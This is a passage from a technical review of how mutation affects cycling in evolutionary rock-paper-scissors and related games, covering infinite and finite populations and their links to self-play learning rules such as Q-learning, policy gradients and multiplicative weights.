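Each pathway reduces the growth rate by μ/2, whichever strategies it connects, so within this class of patterns only the total amount of mutation matters. At the threshold, mutation changes the strategy of β/9 of the population per unit of time in all four patterns, or 2.5% if β is 0.225. Mutation from rock to paper to scissors damps the cycle as much as mutation in the opposite direction, even though it follows the direction in which selection already drives the population.

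With a single mutation pathway, the resting point moves slightly away from equal shares. The threshold is close to β/3, and for β = 0.225 it is 0.074. Toupo and Strogatz found exactly the same threshold whether rock mutates into paper or paper into rock, and could not explain why.

At high mutation rates, however, the two directions lead to different outcomes. If paper mutates into rock fast enough, scissors die out, because mutation turns the players that scissors beat into players that beat scissors. Since no strategy mutates into scissors, they can't return, and rock and paper coexist. For β = 0.225, this takes a mutation rate of about 0.5, roughly seven times the rate at which the cycle ends. Some patterns with two pathways also cause a strategy to die out at high mutation rates, but mutation from rock to paper alone does not.

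Toupo and Strogatz found limit cycles at arbitrarily low mutation rates in every mutation pattern they analysed, provided that β is positive and proportionally small enough for a comparison with zero-sum play to be useful. They suspect that this holds for all patterns, but proved it only for single pathways and for patterns in which equal shares of the strategies are an equilibrium. The conjecture came from a different game, studied in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), where the strategies are always cooperating, always defecting and copying the opponent's last move, and copying carries a small cost. Limit cycles also appeared in that game, arbitrarily close to the point where the mutation rate and the cost are both zero. For more than three strategies, *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (2024) mentions a proof of Hopf bifurcations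 and limit cycles in certain games whose payoff tables repeat the same row, shifted by one place each time.

### Mutation at birth and mistakes in play

In the equation used so far, players mutate at a fixed rate whatever they earn. Biologists often assume instead that mutation happens when a parent is copied, so that strategies with more offspring also produce more mutants. Toupo and Strogatz left this case open, and Chakraborty and colleagues took it up. They gave every strategy a baseline payoff c, large enough to keep all birth rates from being negative, and let each newborn differ from its parent with probability q. The cycle then ends if

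q > 2β / (18c − 3β).

With β = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is about 0.039. The outcome is much the same as before because the baseline births supply mutants at a steady rate of cq/2 along each pathway. In the zero-sum game, any positive q damps the cycle, but only because of the baseline. Without it, the average payoff at equal shares would be zero, and mutation would have no net births to act on.

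Mutation also differs from mistakes in play, where a player keeps its strategy but sometimes makes the wrong move. In *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games*, Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues (2021) studied a version of the game in which the mixture is unstable and found that such mistakes can break the cycle and leave only one strategy. Mutation between all three strategies can't do this, because it keeps reintroducing the other two.

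### When mutation stabilises other games

Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, point out that sufficiently rare mutation does not change the stability of a resting point if small deviations from it clearly grow or clearly shrink. It can matter only in borderline cases, such as zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where selection neither amplifies nor corrects a deviation.

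Bauer and colleagues examined borderline cases, which are common in games between two or more populations. In any such game, populations without mutation can never settle at a mixed equilibrium. They added mutation as a pull of total strength M towards a fixed mix of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors with uniform mutation, M equals 3μ. At any given state, the pull lowers all the growth rates of small deviations by exactly M. If the pull doesn't move the equilibrium, and the growth rates there were zero, then any pull, however weak, makes the equilibrium attract the populations.

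In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Without mutation, the populations circle around the even mixture of heads and tails, but any mutation towards that mixture makes them settle there. In a coordination game, both players earn 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. The even mixture is again an equilibrium, but deviations from it grow at a rate of 0.5, so mutation weaker than 0.5 can't stabilise it. Bauer and colleagues proved that whenever deviations from an equilibrium grow, mutation must exceed a minimum strength to stabilise it, so rare mutation fails.

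Even when the growth rate is zero, mutation may not stop the cycle. If mutation favours a mix other than the equilibrium, the resting point moves, and selection may amplify deviations at its new position. Bauer and colleagues therefore left open which equilibria rare mutation stabilises regardless of the mix it favours. They did show that no strategy at the resting point earns more than M above its population's average, so the resting point is close to equilibrium in terms of payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, this keeps exploitability below 2M, which is 0.006 for M = 0.003. Stronger mutation damps the cycle faster but raises this bound.

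Bomze and Burger (1995), in *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games*, proved a related result for populations whose members can themselves play mixed strategies. One rock-paper-scissors population might have equal numbers of pure rock, paper and scissors players, while another has only members who pick each move at random. Both populations play each move a third of the time, and so does any blend of the two. Selection favors none of these populations over the others, so they form a continuum of resting points along which the population can drift. Mutation breaks the continuum into isolated resting points, each of which attracts the populations near it. The theorem is about resting points, so it does not by itself show that mutation ends a cycle.

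The population's resting point can depend on strategies that hardly anyone plays. Izquierdo and Izquierdo analysed a game with three strategies, one of which always earns less than another. Only mutation keeps this inferior strategy in the population. The other two earn the same against each other, so without mutation they could coexist in any proportion. With rare mutation they settle at one proportion, which depends on how much each earns against the few players of the inferior strategy. Changing those payoffs can move the resting point from almost all of one strategy to almost all of the other, even as the mutation rate approaches zero.

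## What rare mutation does in a finite population

In the equations for an infinite population, a strategy can shrink to a millionth of the population and still recover. In a population of 1,000, a strategy's smallest possible share is one member, and if that member dies or switches, the strategy is gone. Rare mutation in a finite population therefore brings back strategies that have died out, which can restart a cycle that chance has stopped.

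### How chance removes strategies

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review several models of births and deaths in finite populations. In one of them, the Moran process, one member reproduces at each step, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen member. Fitter members are more likely to reproduce, but chance also affects the outcome, so each strategy's share of the population drifts even when all strategies have the same payoff.

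Suppose one mutant appears in a population of N members. When there are j mutants, let γⱼ be the probability that their number falls at the next step, divided by the probability that it rises. The chance that the mutant's descendants take over the whole population is then

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁).

If the mutant has no advantage or disadvantage, every γ equals 1 and ρ is 1/N. If the mutants are always twice as likely to gain a member as to lose one, every γ is ½ and ρ is close to ½, so even a clearly better strategy dies out about half the time.

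In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, selection moves the population around a closed loop. Random births and deaths push it onto other loops, and nothing pulls it back, so it wanders until one strategy dies out. One of the remaining two beats the other, so soon only one is left, and without mutation the cycle cannot restart. Mobilia's approximation applies when each strategy's share is near one third. Extending it beyond that range gives a rough estimate of N/8 time units to the first extinction in a population of N members, or about a dozen laps when N is 1,000.

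### Quasi-cycles

Mutation prevents permanent extinction, but it doesn't necessarily make a finite population settle. Mobilia simulated a variant of the Moran process with 300 members, β = −0.5 and μ = 0.01. According to the equations, the swings should die out within a few laps. In individual runs they continued indefinitely, varying irregularly in size, with a period of about 14.5 time units. Averaged over 200 runs, the shares settled at one third, but only because the runs drifted out of step and their swings cancelled out.

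Mobilia calls these persistent swings quasi-cycles. Selection and mutation would damp them, but random births and deaths keep them going. In much the same way, small random taps keep a pendulum moving, mostly at its natural frequency, when friction would otherwise bring it to rest.

Balancing the two gives the typical size of the swings. Near equal shares, Mobilia's model adds 4(1+3μ)/(9N) per unit of time to the variance of each share, while damping at a rate of r = 3μ − β/6 removes variance at twice that rate. The variance therefore levels off at

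V = 2(1+3μ) / (9Nr).

For Mobilia's run, this gives a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. In the zero-sum game, r is only 3μ, and the standard deviation is about 0.27/√(Nμ). With μ = 0.01, this is 9 percentage points for 1,000 members and 0.9 for 100,000. With μ = 0.001 and 1,000 members, the formula gives 27 percentage points, which is too large for an approximation that assumes small deviations. Strategies will probably come close to extinction repeatedly in that case. So the infinite-population result that any mutation ends the zero-sum cycle is a useful guide only if Nμ is large.

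Mobilia also calculated how long a population starting at equal shares takes to reach a swing of a given size. If the equations predict damping, this time grows exponentially with N. With the simulation's payoffs and mutation rate, a swing of 20 percentage points takes about 33 time units to appear in a population of 300 and roughly 7,000 in a population of 1,000. If the equations predict growing swings, the time grows only with the logarithm of N, because a small random push is enough to start them.

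### Population size and the length of a lap

In an infinite population with a mutation rate below the β/18 threshold, making mutation ten times rarer adds only about 7 time units to each lap. Yang, Rogers and Dawes found that laps in a finite population can be far longer (*Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance*, 2017).

In their model, a loser who meets a winner switches to the winner's strategy at rate 1. Encounters between two winners and one loser add switches at a net rate of β, and each player mutates into each of the other two strategies at rate μ. As N grows, the model approaches the replicator-mutator equation. Several other models of individual behaviour also approach this equation, and Yang and colleagues argue that all reasonable ones should show the same slowdown.

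The outcome depends on μN ln N. In a population where everyone plays rock, paper mutants appear at a rate of Nμ and each needs time of order ln N to take over, so roughly μN ln N new paper mutants would appear during one takeover.

| μN ln N | Behaviour | Length of a lap |
|---|---|---|
| **Well above 1** | Shares stay close to the limit cycle | 3 ln(1/μ), plus a constant |
| **Near 1** | Shares fluctuate widely around the limit cycle | Longer than the equations predict |
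| **Well below 1** | Everyone plays one strategy until a winning mutant appears | About 3/(Nμ) |

Simulations with 131,072 members matched this pattern. When mutation is rare enough for the last row to apply, making it ten times rarer makes each lap ten times longer.

In the middle range, noise can slow the cycle by pushing the population outwards, where the rarest strategy becomes rarer and takes longer to recover, or speed up the cycle by pushing the population inwards. Yang and colleagues calculated both effects numerically and found that the delays outweigh the gains. Noise is weak in a large population, but its effect on the length of a cycle scales with 1/(Nμ), so it can still be considerable if mutation is rare.

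### A worked example with 1,000 members

Suppose N is 1,000, μ is 10⁻⁶ and everyone plays rock. Mutation is rare, since μN ln N is only 0.007. Paper mutants appear at a rate of Nμ = 0.001, or one every 1,000 time units on average. Scissors mutants appear equally often, but they lose to rock and die out.

Yang and colleagues' analysis gives the chance that a paper mutant succeeds. When there are i paper players, the rate at which they lose a member, divided by the rate at which they gain one, is

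γᵢ = 1 / (1 + β + N/i).

The risk of failure is about 0.001 while there is only one mutant, and later steps add almost nothing to it. The mutant therefore takes over in about 99.9% of cases, and the average wait for a successful one is 1,001 time units. The takeover lasts at most 4(1 + ln 999), or about 32, time units on average. A lap consists of three waits and three takeovers, so it takes between 3,000 and 3,100 time units on average, compared with about 41 plus a constant in an infinite population.

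The mutant's near-certain success is specific to this model. In Mobilia's version, members also replace each other at random when payoffs are equal, and the zero-sum payoffs give a first paper mutant a γ of about ½. About half of all paper mutants therefore fail, which doubles the average wait to about 2,000 time units.

A larger population would cycle faster at the same mutation rate. With 10,000 members, the three waits total only 300 time units. With a million members, μN ln N is about 14, and the length of a lap is again close to what the equations predict.

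The payoff imbalance hardly matters in the example. Paper beats rock in the zero-sum game just as it does when β is positive, so the population cycles even though the equations predict that it will settle. When β is negative, a third strategy that appears during a takeover may cause all three to settle into a mixture that lasts for a time exponential in N, so mutation must be rare enough to make such overlaps negligible.

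### Jumps between single-strategy states

In the rare-mutation limit, each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population jumps between states in which everyone plays the same strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has three such states. Let ρ be the probability that a winning mutant takes over. A losing mutant practically never does. Half of all mutants are winning mutants. The table gives the resulting probability of each state once the next mutant has taken over or died out.

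| Everyone now plays | Rock next | Paper next | Scissors next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 − ρ/2 | ρ/2 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 0 | 1 − ρ/2 | ρ/2 |
| **Scissors** | ρ/2 | 0 | 1 − ρ/2 |

The population can only move from rock to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock, so it cycles forever. It visits all three states equally often and stays equally long in each on average, so its time average is the uniform mixture. The length of individual stays varies a lot because a random event ends each one. In the example with 1,000 members, the standard deviation of the lap time is about 1,700 time units.

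This match between the time average and the Nash equilibrium depends on the symmetry of the game. Suppose rock gains 2 from beating scissors, but the other two wins are still worth 1 and the game is still zero-sum. The equilibrium is now one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Without mutation, the replicator equation's average over a lap equals this mixture. But if winning mutants always take over, the jumping population still spends a third of its time in each state, so its time average has an exploitability of 2/3.

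Winning mutants always take over under the imitation rule in Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*. Each member compares its payoff with that of another member chosen at random and copies the other's strategy if the other earns more. If both earn the same, it picks one of the two strategies at random. Only the order of the payoffs matters, so changing the stakes affects the jumps only if it changes who earns more.

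The paper's own example is a public goods game. Cooperators pay into a common pot, which grows and is shared equally by all participants. Defectors take their share without paying, and loners stay out for a small fixed income. Defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it earns no more than they do. It takes over only if a second cooperator appears by chance before the first disappears, which happens half the time. The population therefore spends twice as long in the loner state as in either of the others, and the time average is 50% loners, 25% cooperators and 25% defectors.

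### Cycling with almost all the time in one state

The stays can be much more unequal than that. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but both players score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The population contained three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

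Of the three strategies, always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who switches away from it while everyone else keeps playing it earns less. Yet the finite population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperating and back to always defecting. Over the long run, it could spend essentially all of its time at tit-for-tat.

The jump chain shows how this can happen. An always-cooperating mutant among tit-for-tat players earns as much as they do, because everyone cooperates, so it takes over only by drift, with probability 1/N. Always-defecting mutants spread quickly among always-cooperating players, so a population of always-cooperating players is soon replaced. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses a little in the first round of each game, but two tit-for-tat players gain from cooperating with each other. If games last long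 enough, this gain gives tit-for-tat a good chance of taking over.

Suppose that N is 100, that defectors replace cooperators with probability 1/2 per attempt, and that tit-for-tat replaces defectors with the same probability. Drift can also take the population from always cooperating back to tit-for-tat, again with probability 1/100. The population then spends 96% of its time playing tit-for-tat and 2% in each of the other two states. The population never stops cycling, but an observer could easily mistake a long period of tit-for-tat for convergence.

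García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, object that the choice of strategies favours this result. Two of the three strategies cooperate fully with their own kind, so a population would spend two thirds of its time cooperating even without selection. The recent paper *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise makes an unbiased set of strategies its first principle for building such models.

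### When some mutations are more likely than others

García and Traulsen extended the set to all eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move. Each strategy has a three-digit code. The digits give its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection, in that order, with 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Tit-for-tat is 001 and always defecting is 111.

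When every strategy could mutate into every other with equal probability, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. García and Traulsen then allowed mutations to change only one digit of a strategy's code at a time. Always defecting could no longer turn directly into tit-for-tat, because their codes differ in two digits. Tit-for-tat now led over a much smaller range, and always defecting overtook it at much weaker selection. The pattern of mutation therefore mattered even though mutation was rare in both cases.

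With two strategies, A and B, the reason is easy to see. In the rare-mutation limit,

time in A / time in B = (m_BA ρ_A) / (m_AB ρ_B),

where m_BA is the rate at which B mutates into A, and ρ_A is the chance that a single A mutant takes over a population of B. Making both mutation rates ten times smaller leaves the ratio unchanged. Making only one of them smaller shifts it by a factor of ten. As long as selection is not infinitely strong, a sufficiently uneven pair of mutation rates can outweigh any disadvantage in the payoffs.

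The same reasoning applies to rock-paper-scissors. If rock mutates into paper a tenth as often as paper mutates into scissors or scissors into rock, the population plays rock 83% of the time. If each strategy mutates only into the one it beats, the cycle practically stops, because every mutant loses to the residents. In an infinite population, by contrast, mutation in either direction around the cycle damps the cycling equally.

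### When mutation is frequent

The jump chain no longer applies if new mutants appear before earlier ones have taken over or died out. Traulsen and colleagues require μN² to be far below 1, where μ is now the probability of mutation per update step. This condition is stricter than Yang and colleagues' because it also covers mutants with no advantage, which need about N² steps to take over by drift. A winning mutant in rock-paper-scissors needs only about N ln N steps.

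Traulsen and colleagues argue that people try out new strategies much more often than genes mutate. In experiments with compulsory public goods games, about 20% of players cooperate even though defecting pays more. They therefore regard mutation rates above 10% as reasonable for models of human behaviour.

Such high mutation rates can reverse the outcome. In one of their simulations, a population of 100 played a compulsory public goods game. The population contained cooperators, defectors and punishers, who cooperate but also give up some of their own payoff to fine defectors. With rare mutation, cooperators replaced punishers by drift, and defectors then took over. When half of all updates were random choices, cooperators became the most common type. Mutation kept each strategy's share at a sixth or more on average, so there were always punishers to fine the defectors, and cooperators benefited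 without giving up payoff to punish. In the same game without punishers, defectors remained the most common type at every mutation rate.

Researchers nevertheless often assume rare mutation, partly because it makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that estimated mutation rates are far above the range where this approximation is valid.

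## Does a learning agent behave like an evolving population?

In an infinite population, any amount of mutation ends the cycle in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. Applying this result to self-play requires assuming that learning changes an agent's strategy as the replicator equation changes a population, that each learning step is very small, that the game is zero-sum, and that mutation reaches every strategy that matters. Some simple learning rules follow the replicator equation exactly. The other three assumptions fail more often, and the amount of mutation an agent needs depends on how badly they fail.

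### Populations inside an agent and populations of agents

A learning agent can stand for a whole population or for one member of it. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) treat an agent as a whole population, so an agent that plays rock 60% of the time stands for a population in which 60% of the members play rock. But in a league, each agent is more like a single member.

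| Evolving population | Inside one policy | In a league |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of a strategy** | Probability of an action | Share of games played against agents that use it |
| **Selection** | The learning rule | Matchmaking, or copying of strong agents |
| **Mutation** | Exploration, or a pull towards other actions | New or reset agents |
| **Population size** | Roughly 1 divided by the step size | Number of agents |

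In a policy, mutation is any process that shifts probability between actions regardless of their rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret it as a learner's mistakes. These mistakes change the policy itself, unlike mistakes in play.

The two correspondences can apply at once, because the agents in a league also learn. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, modelled a large population in which each member has its own mixed strategy and adjusts it by reinforcement. Describing such a population requires tracking how its members are distributed over all possible mixed strategies. The replicator equation is a special case of the resulting equation.

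The exact results below concern probabilities inside a policy, because few leagues let agents multiply in proportion to their success.

### Learning rules that follow the replicator equation

Cross learning is one of the simplest rules in reinforcement learning. The agent needs only a reward r between 0 and 1, and no knowledge of the game or its opponent. After each game, it moves its strategy a fraction αr of the way towards always playing the action it just played, where α is the step size.

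Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. An agent with α = 0.01 plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. If it plays paper and wins, paper rises to 20.8%, while rock falls to 59.4% and scissors to 19.8%. Replacing a random 1% of a population with paper players would have the same effect.

The expected change follows from averaging over the actions the agent might play. With probability xᵢ it plays action i, and xᵢ rises by αr(1 − xᵢ). Otherwise it plays another action, and xᵢ falls by αrxᵢ. Together these give

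expected change in xᵢ = α xᵢ (fᵢ − φ),

where fᵢ is the expected reward of action i and φ is the agent's average reward. This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, give conditions under which the learning process itself, and not just its average, follows the equation in the continuous-time limit. In simulations of three games with two actions each, Bloembergen and colleagues found that Cross learners with a step size of 0.001 closely followed the predicted paths.

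Follow-the-regularised-leader, the family of rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied, reaches the same equation by another route. The agent adds up what each action would have earned so far. If the penalty that keeps its choice spread out is the sum of the terms xᵢ ln xᵢ (negative entropy), the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to its total, yᵢ. For any two actions, therefore,

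ln xᵢ − ln xⱼ = yᵢ − yⱼ.

In continuous time, the right-hand side changes at a rate of fᵢ − fⱼ. Under the replicator equation, ln xᵢ changes at a rate of fᵢ − φ, so the left-hand side also changes at a rate of fᵢ − fⱼ. Abe and colleagues proved that with a suitable extra term in the totals, the rule follows the replicator-mutator equation.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used rules, includes something like mutation from the start. The agent estimates the value of each action and plays each with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where the exploration rate T controls how often it plays actions that look inferior. Bloembergen and colleagues describe the resulting equation as selection plus mutation. On the time scale of the replicator equation, it reads

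dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ) − T xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σ xₖ ln xₖ),

where the sum runs over all actions. Ordinary Q-learning deviates from this equation because it updates only the action it has just played, so it learns about rare actions more slowly. A variant called frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by dividing each update by the action's probability.

When the three actions in rock-paper-scissors have nearly equal probabilities, the exploration term shrinks deviations at a rate of T, and uniform mutation shrinks them at a rate of 3μ. The two therefore have the same effect there when T = 3μ, but they differ enormously for rare actions. If almost all play is rock and scissors earns 1 less than rock, mutation at μ = 0.0033 keeps scissors at about 0.3%. The matching exploration rate, T = 0.01, lets scissors fall to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an agent that samples its actions would never play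 it in practice.

### Endless returns in zero-sum games

Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem that learners keep returning close to their starting point requires a fully mixed equilibrium, one that uses every action. The proof tracks the differences between the actions' total payoffs. Each action's payoff depends only on the opponent's policy. As a result, a set of nearby starting points can change shape but not volume as the players learn, so it can't shrink onto the equilibrium.

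A second step shows that the paths also can't run off to infinity. With the entropy penalty, a measure of the two players' combined distance from equilibrium stays constant. In rock-paper-scissors, this means the product of all six probabilities, three for each player, never changes. Poincaré proved that when the dynamics preserve volume and the paths stay within bounds, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its start.

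The cycling need not be regular. In the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors that Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied in 2002, a tie can give one player a small gain and the other a small loss. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) reports that chaotic paths are finely interwoven with regular ones, so one can't tell in advance which kind a starting point will produce.

If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses, and any cycling continues among the rest. For example, adding a fourth move that always loses to rock, paper and scissors would not end the cycle. If the only equilibrium is for each player to choose a single action, the players converge to it without any mutation, so a zero-sum game doesn't have to cycle, even under a rule that follows the replicator equation exactly.

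### What policy gradients change

Many deep reinforcement learning systems use policy gradients, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that most increases expected reward. The network's last layer usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. In a table with one score per action, the policy gradient changes a score at a rate of

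xᵢ (fᵢ − φ).

The replicator equation requires a rate of fᵢ − φ. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the extra factor xᵢ makes an action the agent has almost abandoned very slow to recover. The table shows how long an action takes to reach a probability of 50% if it earns 1 more than the only alternative.

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
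|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 2.2 time units | 6.6 time units |
| **0.01** | 4.6 | 54 |
| **0.001** | 6.9 | 506 |

A steady supply of mutants matters more to such a learner. If mutation adds probability directly at rate μ, an action that starts at zero probability recovers in about 1.1/√μ time units. If mutation is ten times rarer, recovery takes about three times as long, whereas under the replicator equation it takes only about 2.3 time units longer.

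The extra factor does not by itself stop the cycle or widen it. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors against the latest copy, let P again be the product of the three probabilities and S the sum of their pairwise products. Under the softmax policy gradient, S³/P² stays constant, so the policy still moves round a closed loop. It moves at about a third of the replicator's speed close to equal probabilities, and far more slowly near the edges.

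In a biased version of the game with unequal stakes, however, Hennes and colleagues found that the policy gradient's time average missed the equilibrium, while the replicator equation's converged to it. They also tested how well each rule adapts to a change in the opponent, using matching pennies against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the amount by which a learner's total falls short of what the best single action would have earned. The policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, it grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. A discrete version of follow-the-regularised-leader kept regret nearly constant in both cases.

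Hennes and colleagues removed the factor by changing one line of the algorithm so that the update skips the gradient through the softmax function. The new method adapted faster than ordinary policy gradients in two small poker games and a bidding card game. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that natural gradient ascent also recovers the replicator equation. Natural gradient ascent measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the scores.

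A replicator-style update recovers faster but has higher variance when the agent learns only from actions it has played. It has to divide by the probability of the chosen action, so a rare action causes a large jump. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies by that probability, which cancels the division. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) reported this higher variance in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* and proposed a compromise between the two updates.

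A neural network also uses the same weights to determine the policy in many situations, so an update that makes an action more likely in one position can change the agent's play in another. It is as if selection in one population altered the shares of strategies in neighbouring populations. The convergence guarantee of Hennes and colleagues is for policies stored in tables, which don't have this problem.

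### Steps of finite size

Training proceeds in separate updates. The multiplicative weights rule is the step-by-step version of follow-the-regularised-leader with an entropy penalty. In each round, it multiplies every action's probability by e^(η × payoff), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

When the earlier policy of 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors plays zero-sum rock-paper-scissors against its own copy, rock earns 0, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4. With η = 0.1, the rule multiplies the probability of paper by 1.0408 and that of scissors by 0.9608. Because the three payoffs add up to zero, these multiplications leave the product P unchanged. But the probabilities now add up to 1.00032, and dividing all three by that number reduces P by about 0.1%.

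The sum exceeds 1 at every step unless all actions earn the same. This is because the exponential function curves upwards, so the gain on actions that earn more than average outweighs the loss on those that earn less. P therefore keeps falling, and the policy spirals outwards towards the edge.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this movement away from equilibrium occurs in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. It also occurs with decreasing step sizes, with other penalties and in networks of more than two agents. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved that any constant step size leads the agents to the edge. But if the game's only equilibrium is fully mixed and the steps are small, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily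 close to zero and recover.

Learning from sampled actions doesn't prevent the outward drift either, according to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021). A related theorem in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) covers almost all zero-sum games but not classical rock-paper-scissors, which Cheung's theorem does cover.

Mutation can counter the drift if it is strong enough. Near equal probabilities in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the replicator-mutator equation turns a deviation around the centre at 1/√3 radians per unit of time and shrinks it at a rate of 3μ. A step of size η follows the same direction in a straight line, which multiplies the deviation by

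1 − 3μη ± iη/√3.

The imaginary part represents the turn, and its sign gives the direction. The new distance from the centre, divided by the old one, is the square root of

(1 − 3μη)² + η²/3.

The swings die out if this expression is below 1. Multiplying out the bracket and dividing by 6η turns the condition into

μ > η/18 + 1.5 μ²η.

The last term is negligible when mutation is rare, so μ has to exceed about η/18.

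| Step size η | Growth of the swing per lap without mutation | Mutation rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.001** | 0.2% | 0.00006 |
| **0.01** | 1.8% | 0.0006 |
| **0.1** | 20% | 0.0056 |

With η = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, for example, the multiplier's size is 1.00137, so small swings double about every 508 updates, or every 4.7 laps, although the continuous equation predicts that they die out. Raising μ to 0.01 reduces the multiplier's size to 0.99867. The swings then shrink by a factor of e every 751 updates, or about seven laps, compared with the three laps that the continuous equation predicts.

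A finite step therefore has almost the same effect as a payoff imbalance. The threshold mutation rate in the infinite population was β/18, so a step size of 0.1 destabilises the zero-sum game about as much as making losses 10% larger than wins. If the imbalance β and the step size η are both small and positive, the agent needs a mutation rate of roughly (β + η)/18. An engineer can use smaller steps instead of more mutation, but training then takes more updates.

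A recent convergence theorem contains a similar condition. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, studied a gradient method in which only one player feels a pull of strength M. They proved convergence if

η ≤ M / (M² + ‖A‖²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the payoff table can stretch a vector. For rock-paper-scissors it is √3. The calculation above, with M = 3μ, gives η < 2M/(M² + 1/3), which has the same form. For M = 0.03, the theorem allows steps up to 0.01, whereas the calculation allows 0.18. The two numbers refer to different update rules, and the theorem guarantees convergence from any starting point, while the calculation only covers small deviations.

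Finite steps also add random fluctuations. One birth replaces 1/N of a population of N members, and one game of Cross learning replaces a fraction αr of the policy. The policy therefore fluctuates roughly like a population of 1/α members, or B/α if each update averages over B games. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 games per update, the equivalent population is 100,000, and chance matters little at μ = 0.01. Larger batches reduce this noise but not the outward spiral, which persists even with exact payoffs.

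### Rewards that are not zero-sum

A game between two players with one winner and one loser is zero-sum for the purposes of learning, whatever rewards the developer chooses, as long as a win is worth more than a loss. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that their result still holds after multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them. With only two outcomes, these changes can turn any such pair of rewards into 1 and −1.

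Ties can upset this, because they have to be worth exactly halfway between a win and a loss. Suppose a player gets 3 points for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win is then worth 2 more than a tie and a loss 1 less, which corresponds to β = −0.5. A single policy playing its own copy settles under these rewards, but two separate agents do not, because a negative β destabilises them as much as a positive one does. They need a mutation rate above 0.028 to settle, with rewards scaled so that a win is worth 1 more than a tie.

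Shaped rewards, which developers add to guide learning, can cause a smaller imbalance. Suppose both agents receive a small penalty per move, and games with a winner last longer than ties, so each player's total penalty is 0.01 larger in a game with a winner. Compared with a tie, a win is then worth 0.99 and a loss −1.01, which makes β about 0.02. The cycle then continues at μ = 0.001, even with infinitely small steps.

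Shapley's game of 1964 is the classic example of learning that fails to converge outside zero-sum games. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first wants to match the second, and the second wants to be one ahead of the first, with 1 counting as one ahead of 3. A player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. If both start at 1, the second player prefers 2, so the first moves to 2, the second to 3, and so on. Shapley proved that fictitious play never settles in this game. The players stay at each pair of choices longer than at the previous pair, by a constant factor, so even the time averages of their choices keep moving.

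With its numbers relabelled, Shapley's game is rock-paper-scissors in which a loss scores the same as a tie, so β = −1. For two agents that follow the replicator equation with small steps, deviations from the equilibrium therefore grow at a rate of 1/6 − 3μ. The mutation rate μ has to exceed 1/18 (about 0.056) to stop this growth. Mutation is then no longer rare, because each strategy changes into another at a total rate of 11% per unit of time.

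Players in such games sometimes earn more when they don't settle down. In Shapley's cycle, one of the two players succeeds in every round, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, where both choose at random. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, give a general condition under which learning that fails to converge earns the players more in total than the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, by contrast, describes agents with closely aligned interests whose fixed step sizes lead to chaos, so that they fail to coordinate and earn less on average than at equilibrium.

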